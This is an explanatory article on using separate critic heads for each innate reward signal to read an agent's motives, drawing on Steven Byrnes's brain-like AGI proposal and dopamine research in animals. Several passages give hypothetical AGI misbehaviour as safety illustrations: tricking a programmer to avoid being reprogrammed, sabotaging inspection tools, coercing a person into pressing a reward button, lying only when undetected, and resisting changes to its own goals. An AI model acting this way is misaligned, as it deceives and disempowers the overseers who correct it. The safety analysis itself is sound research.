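# Separate critics for separate innate signals as a way to read an agent's motives

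## Rewards, critics and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent may be a program, a robot or, in some theories of the brain, an animal. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, high when things go well and low or negative when they go badly. Most agents also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come, usually with a single estimate that covers everything. Some designs instead keep a separate estimate for each built-in signal, such as pain, food or social approval.

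Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, proposed such a design in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person. Byrnes hoped the separate estimates would show people why an agent favours a plan, even when they cannot understand the plan itself. The proposal builds on standard parts of reinforcement learning.

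### Reward, policy and value

A dog is standing in the hallway of a house. Its bowl is in the kitchen, its owner is in the living room, and the owner's slippers are by the front door. Suppose the dog gets reward only from food in its mouth and praise from its owner. Each situation the dog can be in is a state. Its policy determines what it does in each state, and may involve chance. In the hallway, for example, the dog might head for the kitchen seven times out of ten and pick up the slippers the other three.

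Standing in the hallway brings no reward, because the hallway contains neither food nor praise, but it is still a good place to be because both are close by. The value function gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps following its policy. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value as the first practical pitfall. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers on the same scale. Value also depends on the policy. If the dog usually lies down and sleeps when it reaches the kitchen, the kitchen has a low value for it even when the bowl is full.

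A related function, the Q-function, gives the expected future reward of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A dog in a hallway, for example, has one Q-value for walking to the kitchen and another for fetching the slippers. An agent can then choose the action with the highest Q-value. With state values alone, it would also have to know where each action leads.

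Most agents give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With a factor of 0, only the next reward would count.

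### Learning a value one step at a time

An agent receives rewards from its environment, but it has to estimate values from experience. It could wait until the end of the day, add up all the rewards it received after leaving the hallway, and adjust its estimate of the hallway's value accordingly. With temporal-difference learning, the agent instead corrects each estimate as soon as it observes the next state.

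Suppose the dog's current estimate for the hallway is 4. It walks to the kitchen and finds a crumb on the way, which is a reward of 1. Its current estimate for the kitchen is 6. Leaving discounting aside, this one step suggests that the hallway was worth 1 + 6 = 7. The old estimate was 4, so the error is 3. One step might be a fluke, and the dog therefore moves its estimate only part of the way. With a learning rate of one half, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. The general rule is:

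new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × next estimate − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. If the dog repeats the walk, finds another crumb each time and still rates the kitchen at 6, its estimate for the hallway rises to 6.25, then 6.625, and approaches 7.

The kitchen's value of 6 was also an estimate, which the dog had formed on earlier visits when it went from the kitchen to the bowl. The hallway takes its value from the kitchen, and the garden path will eventually take its value from the hallway. Value spreads backwards like this, one step at a time, from the places where reward arrives to places and actions with no obvious connection to reward.

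Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values when the policy stays fixed, the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Larger problems have too many states for a table. Backgammon has roughly 10^20 positions, so the program Gerald Tesauro trained in the early 1990s used a neural network to estimate a new position's value from its similarity to familiar ones. Networks made the method practical at that scale, but they weaken the guarantees, and a trained value function's estimates can be wrong. According to Murphy's overview, Q-learning, a temporal-difference method for learning Q-values, may diverge when an approximation replaces the table.

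### Acting from habit and acting from a plan

Many agents have an actor, which learns the policy, and a critic, which learns to predict future reward. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic's temporal-difference error as feedback that the actor uses to improve the policy. The dog's walk to the kitchen turned out better than expected by 3, so the critic raises its estimate for the hallway and the actor becomes more likely to choose the kitchen from there. A walk that went worse than expected would have had the opposite effect on both.

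After enough repetitions, the actor can send the dog to the kitchen without using any estimate. This habit is fast and usually works, but it changes slowly. If the owner moves the bowl to the garage one night, the dog will still go to the kitchen the next morning, and perhaps for several mornings after, until repeated disappointments weaken the habit.

An agent can also plan, which requires a world-model, a learned model of how things are and what would happen if it acted. If a dog with a world-model has seen its owner carry the bowl to the garage, it can imagine going to the kitchen and not finding the bowl, imagine going to the garage instead, and then go straight there. The critic has a different role in planning, because it scores imagined outcomes before the agent commits to any of them.

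Psychologists test whether a mouse has a model of a maze by changing the reward at the end. Switching routes quickly would suggest that it has one, whereas a mouse without a model would have to reach the end several times before its choices changed. A commenter raised this test in reply to Byrnes, who answered that "model-based" and "model-free", the usual terms for agents with and without a world-model, each cover many different algorithms. Many agents also combine the two approaches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has a policy output that suggests promising moves and a value output that rates positions, and it uses both to search ahead.

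### What a single value leaves out

Some weeks later the dog is in the hallway again, and its critic gives two plans the same score. Walking to the kitchen scores 7 because it leads to food, and fetching the slippers scores 7 because the owner makes a fuss of any dog that brings them. Someone who could read the critic's output would see the two equal scores but not the reasons for them.

The difference between the two plans matters for predicting what the dog will do. If the owner goes away for a week and a neighbour fills the bowl without a word, the slippers lose all their value to the dog, while the kitchen keeps its value. Knowing the dog's motive means knowing which changes in the world would change its choice, and nobody can work that out from the total of 7 alone. A third plan, stealing the roast from a hot stove, might also total 7, with 10 for the food minus 3 for a burnt nose.

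Anderson and colleagues point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) that comparing an agent's Q-values shows a person how strongly it prefers one action to another, but not the benefits and drawbacks behind that preference. Byrnes describes a more worrying case, in which engineers somehow establish that a powerful AI is thinking about its own thinking. The critic would output the same high number whether the thought was part of a plan to sabotage the tools they use to inspect the AI or an improvement to its reasoning that they would welcome.

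Long chains of learning make motives even harder to read. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has watched football for years and considers himself a fan, but may never have noticed that the habit took hold because it helped him fit in with his friends. Temporal-difference learning offers a simple explanation. At each step, it passes value back without recording where that value came from. By the time value has passed from the friends' approval to the man's self-image and then to watching football, it carries no trace of the friends. Ends and means also look alike, since the critic assigns high value to both food and the walk to the food.

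### One critic head for each signal

The information is lost because the agent adds its rewards together before it learns from them. The total reward is usually a sum of components, such as food and praise, so a designer can delay the addition by passing each component to the critic separately. The critic then needs one output, called a critic head, for each component, but the heads can share a network. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a deep-learning version in which the heads share the network's lower layers and separate only near the end.

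Every head follows the same temporal-difference rule as before, but learns from its own component alone. The dog's first walk to the kitchen then looks like this, again with a learning rate of one half and no discounting:

| | Single value | Food head | Praise head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for the hallway | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward on the way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate for the kitchen | 6 | 6 | 0 |
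| Error | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| New estimate for the hallway | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

The single error of 3 combined two corrections in opposite directions. The dog had mostly gone from the hallway to its owner before, so in the hallway it expected praise and little food. Walking to the kitchen brought more food than it expected and no praise. To choose between plans, the dog still needs one number for each, the composite value, which in the simplest case is the sum of the heads. The kitchen and the slippers both still come to 7, but an observer can now see that the kitchen's 7 is all food and the slippers' 7 is all praise.

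The heads are readable because they have labels. Innate signals, such as food and pain, come from fixed, built-in circuitry or code, not from learning. The designer knows which innate signal trains each head and uses that signal's name as the head's label.

Nothing else in a learned network comes with a label. Training adjusts millions or billions of initially random settings until the outputs improve, and what the network learns about slippers or kitchens ends up in patterns of activity that nobody chose. Byrnes makes the same point about brains in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's field of view often means a bird is diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise that pattern, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, and so cannot wire them to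 the circuits for running away. Mice appear to have a separate, innate detector for this purpose. An engineer has much the same problem with a trained network, because nothing marks which pattern of activity represents slippers.

Researchers can try to work out what a network has learned after training it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) cautions that some explanations produced this way are plausible but invalid, and that people may trust them when they shouldn't. A critic head has an advantage over such explanations because the engineer labels it before training. The engineer connected the food signal to the food head, and knows this without understanding anything else in the network.

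According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which shares its main title with an earlier survey, looking at the type of reward an agent seeks to maximise is enough to understand its choice of action. Milani and colleagues were more guarded. They thought such explanations might help laypeople but would need further work before anyone could act on them.

The inference from heads to motives could fail in two ways. First, a head's label records where its training signal came from, but the head could come to respond to something else. A praise head might give a high reading for slippers even when the house is empty, and it would still be labeled "praise". Second, even accurate heads may not drive the agent's behavior. In Byrnes's version, the actor learns only from the total error, which is 3 in the table, and not from the separate values of 6 and −3. A dog that goes to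 the kitchen out of habit may keep going after its food head has fallen to zero.

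## The proposal and the argument behind it

Byrnes wrote *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* as a brainstorm, and asked readers to tell him if he was reinventing something. He imagined an AGI whose reward was a sum of parts its programmers could tell apart. Early in training, it might earn reward for correctly predicting the sounds of human speech. Later, it might earn separate rewards for following a command a programmer gave yesterday and one from last week. If the AGI rated a plan highly, the programmer would want to know which command it expected the plan to fulfil.

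### Adding up the rewards later

Reinforcement learning normally uses a single reward number, and Byrnes saw two reasons for this. An agent that chooses between plans has to rank them on one scale. It also has to learn which thoughts to have, since it could never compare every possible thought, and learning can only make a thought more or less likely to come up.

His proposal keeps a single number for both purposes. The agent adds up the heads' outputs when it compares plans, and adds up their errors when it updates its policy. The summed error always equals the error of a single critic, as it did on the dog's first walk to the kitchen, because every term in the temporal-difference error is a sum over the components:

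sum of the heads' errors = total reward + discount factor × sum of the next estimates − sum of the old estimates

The right-hand side is the error of a single critic whose estimate is the composite value. If an agent keeps its estimates in a table and uses the same discount factor and learning rate for every head, it will make the same choices as an agent with one critic. In neural networks, the heads share layers, so training one head changes the features the others use. Byrnes's statement that the change makes no difference at all to behaviour is therefore slightly too strong for them.

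He wanted the separate heads for control as well as interpretability. If the programmers regretted a component, they could leave it out of the sum, and the agent's evaluations would change immediately instead of over months of relearning.

Byrnes expected this to take a few per cent more computing. A network with 20 value outputs is hardly bigger than a network with one, because the connections to the outputs are a tiny share of the total. He thought the predictions might improve, since separating unrelated rewards gives the network information about how the total is made up. Splitting the policy too would take several times as much computing, because each reward would need its own actor, with its own habits. He saw little extra safety in that and left the policy whole, so the agent's habits are not labelled by reward.

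After what he called an "extremely cursory search", Byrnes had found only loosely related work. Readers pointed him to Horde, a 2011 system that learns many predictions side by side, and to OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2 and has extra prediction heads, mostly for diagnosis. One reader thought the closest match was successor features, a method that has a multi-dimensional value function without multi-dimensional policy learning and was designed for something like Byrnes's second purpose. In a note added to the top of the post in August 2021, Byrnes wrote that he now believed the idea was practical, partly because of this literature and partly because he had come to think that the brain does more or less the same thing.

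### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes worked out the brain's version in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he published in 2022 and has revised several times, most recently in 2026. His announcement of the last post, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), compares a brain-like AGI to an agent with an actor, a world-model and a critic with many outputs. In his terms, the Thought Generator is roughly the actor and world-model together, and the Thought Assessors are the critic heads. Both learn from scratch during an animal's life, while the Steering Subsystem, which he places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate.

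Suppose a woman at her desk remembers she has candy in her bag, and her Thought Generator has produced the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now." Byrnes uses "thought" for everything going on in the mind at one moment, including plans, memories and what the person sees. The world-model limits which thoughts are possible. The woman can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar, but she can't believe she is doing so while she sits at a desk in Boston. Within those limits, the Thought Generator could have produced many other thoughts, and reinforcement learning has made some of them more likely than others.

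The Thought Assessors then score the thought. Byrnes supposes there are hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, pain in the arm, goosebumps or tears. They can use anything active in the Thought Generator as evidence, so the sweet-taste assessor gives a high reading before the woman has opened her bag.

A head learns which patterns of activity matter, so nobody has to specify them. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who describes Byrnes's theory in an essay for Asterisk, explains that a Thought Assessor may start with inputs from many neurons. It keeps the connections from neurons that help it predict its signal, and the others weaken. In one of Byrnes's examples, the head that predicts crying has learned to use the neurons that represent kittens shivering in the rain. Those neurons still help him recognise such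 kittens in the world-model if he sees them, but he can also bring on tears by imagining the scene.

Byrnes calls the full set of outputs a scorecard. The genome can specify which wire carries the prediction of a sweet taste, and what to do when that prediction is high, even though it cannot specify which neurons will represent candy.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses, such as pain, hunger and nausea. It releases hormones, triggers some movements and gives the thought an overall rating, which Byrnes calls its valence. A predicted sweet taste raises the valence when a person is hungry, but if they feel very sick, even the plan of eating cake becomes slightly unpleasant.

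A thought with positive valence grows stronger, begins to control the muscles and calls up further thoughts. A thought with negative valence disappears, and the Thought Generator produces another. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave. At a fork in the kelp, it sees the way to a reef where it often feeds, and for a fraction of a second it thinks of turning right. If that thought has a higher valence than the plan to go to the cave, the fish turns. Otherwise the old plan returns and the fish keeps swimming left, perhaps after a slight twitch to the right.

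Both learned parts also change as a result. Each Thought Assessor compares its prediction with the signal the Steering Subsystem actually sent, and adjusts. The Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce the kinds of thoughts that had positive valence. It also improves its world-model by predicting the next sensory input, which requires no reward.

One Thought Assessor predicts the valence itself. Byrnes explains why this matters with the example of going upstairs to fetch a sweater. Putting the sweater on is pleasant, and innate circuits for warmth and touch can register that. They have nothing to register during the thirty seconds on the stairs, yet he keeps climbing. On his account, the Steering Subsystem simply sets the valence to the predicted value during that time. When a reader asked whether all the information that steers thoughts then comes from the learned predictor, Byrnes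 replied that it basically does.

The brain therefore matches the 2021 proposal less closely than his August note suggests. The number that keeps him on the stairs is a single total, and someone who could read only that number would learn as little about his motive as they would about the dog's from its score of 7. The other heads might show that he expects warmth, but not how much the warmth contributes to the total. For an AGI, Byrnes recommends going further and giving each innate drive that adds to the reward its own value function.

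### Reading the scorecard

The Steering Subsystem does not understand candy, taxes or algebra, but the scorecard gives it just enough information about the current thought to react. An engineer who doesn't understand the AGI's world-model either could read the same scorecard. Byrnes calls this ersatz interpretability, "ersatz" meaning an inferior imitation. He uses "real interpretability" to mean being able to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it does, how and why. The heads' outputs, by contrast, cover only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a thought involves eating or things associated with eating in the past.

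Byrnes nevertheless argues that the heads would show at once which innate drive made a thought appealing to an AGI, even to someone with no idea what the thought was about. He thinks this would work even when the thought is many steps removed from the drive. For example, an AGI might favour a way of organising its own thinking because this has helped it brainstorm, which has helped it prove theorems, which has helped it debug code, and so on through ten more links to an innate drive.

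The claim follows from how the heads learn. Each head passes back only its own estimates, so value that came from curiosity stays on the curiosity head no matter how many steps back it is passed. Suppose a plan leads, 15 steps later, to a reward of 10 from curiosity and 5 from social approval. With a discount factor of 0.99, fully trained heads would estimate 8.6 and 4.3 at the start of the plan, while a single critic would give only the total, 12.9. Discounting shrinks both estimates by the same proportion, so curiosity still accounts for two thirds of the total. Likewise, if the football fan who had forgotten why he took up the game had a separate head for social approval, that head would still respond to an evening of football.

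The heads would not show the links in between. Byrnes has wondered whether an AGI could keep a record of those links. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter, and after a while he took it out without knowing why. He imagines a dotted line from an innate drive to the idea of Twitter, and another from there to the idea of reaching into his pocket. The lines would not affect the AGI's behaviour and would exist only for people to inspect. He doesn't know whether this could work.

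Knowing the drive behind a plan may also be little help in judging whether the plan is safe. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post of the series, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. If she reprograms it, it will no longer work on a cure, so a plan to trick her out of doing so scores well. A head trained on progress against cancer would correctly give high readings for both the trick and honest laboratory work. Safety researchers call the underlying problem instrumental convergence, meaning that AIs with very different goals have reason to adopt the same dangerous means, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining money and influence. The engineer would need another head, trained on a signal that responds to deception, to tell the trick from the laboratory work.

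Byrnes worries that the critic heads may offer only "a rather small, foggy, and distorted window" on the AGI's world-model. But studying the world-model directly has four drawbacks, which he lists in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). Some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of tricks a charismatic salesperson uses without being able to name them. If people need careful study to understand one entry, they will struggle with millions. The AGI also keeps learning, so yesterday's analysis may be out of date. And a company that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect it will fall behind a company that doesn't. Critic heads largely avoid these problems, since there are relatively few of them, the engineer chose them in advance, and they produce a reading for every thought without stopping the agent.

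### Other designs with built-in signals

The more distinct signals a scorecard is based on, the more it reveals. If an agent's only innate signal were for survival, every plan would be rated only as more or less good for survival. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that the brain has many specialised training signals, and he gives an evolutionary reason in his Asterisk essay. A reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution therefore supplied more immediate rewards, for food and warmth but also for play and exploration, and these differ between species. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and people pay special attention to faces and voices. He thinks this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

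The innate signals can stay crude. Marblestone gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of professional standing, but Thought Assessors that have learned to predict its reactions can connect the situation to an innate response. He considers Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

Marblestone also sees a substantial overlap with the design that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published in 2022. LeCun's agent tries to minimise a cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Part of the cost comes from hard-wired modules that learning cannot change, each of which gives the agent a basic drive. The rest comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict the hard-wired cost by looking up past situations in the agent's memory and the cost that followed each one.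 Both parts can consist of several modules, whose outputs the agent adds together with adjustable weights.

LeCun's hard-wired modules would have labels, like Byrnes's innate signals, because an engineer writes them. The critic's modules would not automatically get these labels, since LeCun does not match each one to a single hard-wired cost. He aimed to build a capable agent, and the agent can plan well with a critic that predicts the total cost. To read the agent's motives from the critic, an engineer would have to add the matching that Byrnes proposes.

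### Four premises

The argument for reading an agent's motives from its critic heads has four premises:

1. The designer knows what each training signal means.
2. Training makes each head predict the future of its own signal.
3. The head goes on doing so as the agent learns more.
4. The agent's choices depend on the heads.

If all four are true, the heads show part of what the agent wants. They show only part because a head reveals the source of a plan's appeal but not the plan itself, and because a motive without a head can't be read.

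Knowing what a signal means is easier than choosing a good signal. A reward that matches what the designer wants is called outer aligned, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to design one for an AGI. A head can be readable even if its reward is not outer aligned. An engineer who foolishly rewarded an AGI for gaining influence could still learn from the influence head that the AGI was after influence. But a head is misleading when its signal measures something other than what its name suggests. One of Byrnes's examples is a button that a person presses whenever the AGI does what they meant. The designer might label the head "helpfulness", but it would predict button presses. It could give its highest reading for a plan to torture the person until they pressed the button, and training it to predict presses more accurately would not correct the label.

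Training can also fail to connect a head to its signal. Suppose an AGI receives a penalty for lying, and people catch every lie it tells during training. The penalty then fits "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" equally well. A head that had learned the second lesson would look faultless until the AGI thought of a lie nobody would discover. A mistake about causes has a similar effect. If Tessa punches Byrnes in the stomach and he mistakes her for her twin sister Jessa, he will flinch the next time he sees Jessa. Engineers can compare a head's predictions with the signals that arrive later, but only for plans the agent carries out. Byrnes expects the worst errors on new ideas, which the head has to judge by their resemblance to old ones.

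A head that was accurate when the engineers tested it may not stay accurate. Byrnes describes an AGI that has been helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that persuades it that everything has a mind. When it applies its old values to its new picture of the world, it no longer values human lives above rocks. Its critic learned from the old concepts, so a reading with the same label may mean something different once it is based on the new ones. The AGI might also deliberately interfere with its own learning, since an agent with goals has a reason to prevent changes to them, including changes from its own training. Byrnes doesn't think it's realistic to make this impossible for a highly intelligent AGI. He hopes that by the time it can interfere, it will approve of how its values are changing.

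Byrnes thinks that whether people can trust the heads of a very powerful AGI is essentially the problem of inner alignment, or getting the learned values to match the innate reward. That problem covers whether the heads are accurate, both at first and after years of learning, but not whether the agent acts on them, since an agent acting from habit may never consult its critic. Byrnes answers that AGIs become dangerous when they come up with clever plans their programmers didn't think of, and that an agent would almost certainly have to consult its value function to do that.

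## Whether brains keep separate critics

Byrnes came to see his proposal as practical partly because he thinks the brain does something similar. If he is right, capable agents with separate critic heads have already evolved. Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain has something like a critic, but they disagree about whether it learns one value or many.

The evidence for a critic comes from neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine in other parts of the brain. These neurons fire faster when an animal gets more reward than it expected and slower when it gets less, so they seem to carry the temporal-difference error. Much of the dopamine goes to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, where it strengthens or weakens connections from the cortex. In the standard theory, all the dopamine neurons broadcast the same error, and the striatum learns a single value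 from it.

In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors "probably too simple". Dopamine also ramps up as animals approach a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences the choice of action. They would keep the idea of a prediction error but modify it. Separate critics are one possible modification.

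### The proposed loops

In Byrnes's account, a typical Thought Assessor is a group of neurons in the striatum or a related structure, such as part of the amygdala. It sends its prediction to a particular place in the hypothalamus or brainstem. A training signal comes back, often from the same place and through dopamine neurons, and corrects the prediction. Many of these loops run in parallel, each for one signal that matters to the body.

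One loop might predict goosebumps. The genome would determine which neurons in the amygdala make the prediction, where they send it and which signal trains them. Experience would determine what activates the neurons, perhaps a cold lake for one person and a national anthem for another. An anatomist who found these neurons could label them "goosebumps" in any human brain.

Heads like this would take up only a small part of the brain. Byrnes assigns most of the striatum to predicting valence, the overall rating of a thought. Dozens to hundreds of other predictors, for things like freezing, stress hormones and immune activity, would share parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens, which lies at the bottom of the striatum.

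Some of this is well established. Dopamine changes connections in the striatum, and along the pathways from cortex to striatum to midbrain, neighbouring places mostly connect to neighbouring places. The genome can also wire small groups of neurons differently. For example, two groups in the amygdala that come from different cells in the embryo respond in different situations and connect to different targets.

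The conjecture is that each small group has its own narrow training signal and learns to predict it. Byrnes says he has no really solid evidence either way. The fibres leaving these regions form a tangle that anatomists struggle to describe. He would expect this if hundreds of groups had hundreds of targets, but many other arrangements would also produce it. In 2024 he cut most of an argument based on the variety of dopamine signals, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that at least one of the experiments he cited had a different explanation.

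### Different dopamine neurons for different rewards

Insects have the clearest separate channels. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which different dopamine neurons responded to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. In fruit flies, many dopamine neurons connect to the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. Each of its compartments has its own dopamine neurons and output neurons, so the mushroom body looks a lot like a critic with several heads.

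*Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021) compares these compartments to the mammalian striatum, where dopamine neurons with different targets may respond to reward, novelty, threat or movement. The logic behind the division is still unclear. Fly brains can keep such signals apart, but mammalian brains could still work differently.

Millidge and colleagues propose that mammals learn a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weight each value by the animal's current need:

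composite value = hunger × food value + thirst × water value + …

As in Byrnes's proposal, each value has its own temporal-difference error, and the total matches a single critic's as long as the needs stay the same. Separate values help when the needs change. Suppose the dog in the hallway has just eaten a huge meal, which lowers the weight on food from 1 to 0.2. The kitchen, which scored 7 for food alone, immediately scores 1.4, while the slippers still score 7 for praise. A dog with a single critic would have to visit the kitchen several times before its estimate fell.

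An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) shows how fast such a change can be. Rats learned that one lever went with sugar and another with extremely salty water, which they hated. The researchers then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats went straight to the salt lever, before tasting the salt again. If they had learned only a single value for that lever, it would still have been strongly negative, so they must also have learned that the lever meant salt. A salt head would supply that information.

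A rat with a world-model could have done the same by remembering what followed the lever. Millidge and colleagues object that this kind of planning probably needs a cortex, whereas fruit flies adjust their behaviour to their needs without one. That makes a simpler mechanism plausible, but rats could still be using their cortex for the task.

For a more direct test, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Armin Lak and colleagues had made from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. They knew of no other published experiment that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while cues signalled different kinds of reward. The monkey saw one of five pictures, each followed 1.5 seconds later by a set amount of juice or banana. Its earlier choices had shown how much it liked each reward, and its two favourites were the largest portions of juice and of banana.

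The neurons' responses to the picture for juice were almost uncorrelated with their responses to the picture for banana. If every neuron carried the same error, the neurons that responded most to one picture should also have responded most to the other. When the researchers shuffled the juice and banana trials 1,000 times, the correlation was higher every time. One neuron's firing closely followed the amount of juice but slowed when the picture signaled the large portion of banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended on the kind of reward.

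But few of the neurons were selective for one reward alone. The sample was very small, with 19 neurons from one monkey. All 19 responded more when the monkey liked the coming reward more, and most seemed to carry a mixture of juice and banana errors. Such mixtures can still train separate values. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with random connections between dopamine neurons and the striatum, and it learned the correct values for both rewards. Reading motives from this network would first require separating the mixed signals, since no single neuron could be matched to just one reward.

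Brains may also learn less about rewards they don't currently need. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than an equally tasty alternative they had encountered when full. Millidge and colleagues account for such results by multiplying each error by the current need. A food head trained this way would learn little about foods the animal discovered when full. An engineer can avoid this problem by training every head all the time.

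### A signal for threat

The best evidence for a separate training signal in mammals comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (2018), Menegas, Akiti and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not track reward value. When they destroyed the dopamine neurons supplying the tail, animals still shied away from new or intense stimuli at first but did not keep avoiding them as normal animals do. The researchers concluded that the striatum has at least two kinds of reinforcement learning, one based on value and one on threat.

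Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, mapped the dopamine signal in 66 mice, at one site in each. They played tones of three volumes and gave drops of water of three sizes. The dopamine response grew with volume only in the tail of the striatum. They then let thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water in an arena where a "monster", an object at the far end, charged back and forth with a loud noise when a mouse came close. Dopamine in the tail responded to the charge but not to water, and dopamine in the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum showed the reverse pattern, although the researchers recorded that region in only three mice.

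The signal also affected behaviour. Mice whose tail dopamine responded more strongly to the monster avoided it more often. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons and then injected a drug that activates dopamine receptors in the tail, the mice avoided the monster again.

The mice also learned to predict the threat. After a day with the moving monster, they avoided a motionless one, which hardly bothered mice that had never seen it move. Destroying one type of tail neuron that dopamine normally excites reduced this kind of avoidance. So the tail has roughly the parts of a critic head: a training signal that carries little or no information about reward, and neurons that help the animal anticipate danger.

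It is less clear that the head should be called "threat", because a loud tone raises dopamine in the tail of the striatum even if it harms nobody. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that the signal varied with the monster's distance and direction from the mouse, and they think it reflects what the animal is sensing at that moment.

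Avoidance doesn't depend on the tail of the striatum alone. When Green and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, mice became worse at both fetching distant water and avoiding the monster. Dopamine there followed the speed at which a mouse approached its current goal, whether water or shelter. A single value for both reward and safety would produce this pattern. According to *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (2022), some dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens respond to both unpleasant events and rewards, and may signal only that something important is happening.

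Other researchers think dopamine in the tail of the striatum teaches habits. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that some dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting the animal's own actions. *Two Learning Systems in the Brain Reveal How Habits Are Formed*, from Neuroscience News, reports that neurons signalling reward errors reach every part of the striatum except the tail, while those signalling movement reach every part except the nucleus accumbens. On this view, the tail would be part of the policy, not a critic. Byrnes also suspects that his small, specialised predictors don't explain the tail.

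### Food, company and pain

A critic for social approval would be one of the most useful to read, so it matters whether the brain keeps social rewards separate from food. In *Interacting neural ensembles in orbitofrontal cortex for social and feeding behaviour*, Jennings, Kim and colleagues (2019) recorded 3,235 neurons from 11 mice in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps process rewards. They found 822 neurons that responded when the mice drank a high-calorie liquid, 331 that responded when a young mouse came near, and 190 that responded to both.

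The researchers then used light to activate 20 chosen neurons in each of six mice. Activating feeding neurons made the mice spend longer licking for the liquid, but in further tests it did not do so when the spout was empty or held a sweet, calorie-free drink. These neurons therefore seem to relate to nourishment more than to licking or reward in general. Activating social neurons made the mice lick less during the first two minutes, and activating neurons that responded to neither food nor company made no difference.

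This shows that separate groups of neurons can push behaviour in different directions, but not that they are separate critics. Jennings and colleagues picked the neurons by their response to food or company that was already there, whereas a critic predicts what is still to come. Animals also need to tell a drink from a mouse for reasons unrelated to motivation, so a world-model would contain such neurons even if the brain had only one value. The same objections apply to the recordings in *Cortical and subcortical activities during food rewards versus social interaction in rats* (2025), where food and company produced different rhythms in the prefrontal cortex.

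Researchers also disagree about whether social rejection has its own signal or shares the one for physical pain. In 2011, Ethan Kross and colleagues scanned the brains of people whose partners had recently left them. Looking at a photo of the former partner activated some of the same regions as painful heat on the arm. If the two share a signal, a head labelled "pain" would also respond to the prospect of rejection.

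Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues challenged this in 2014 with scans of 60 people. A program they trained to recognise the detailed pattern of brain activity during pain did no better than chance at recognising rejection, and one trained on rejection did no better than chance at recognising pain. The smallest patch a scanner can measure contains many thousands of neurons, so two signals can activate the same region without sharing cells. The result makes separate signals more likely, but like the recordings in mice, it concerns what people feel at the time rather than what they expect.

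### One value with varied inputs

Daw's explanation for the variety of dopamine signals needs only one critic. According to The Transmitter, he found that the standard theory didn't easily account for recordings by his collaborator Ben Engelhard, though he had assumed it would. Engelhard had recorded 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice as they ran through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and a mouse got water if it turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the towers, some to the mouse's position and some to the direction it was facing. They mostly responded alike to the water.

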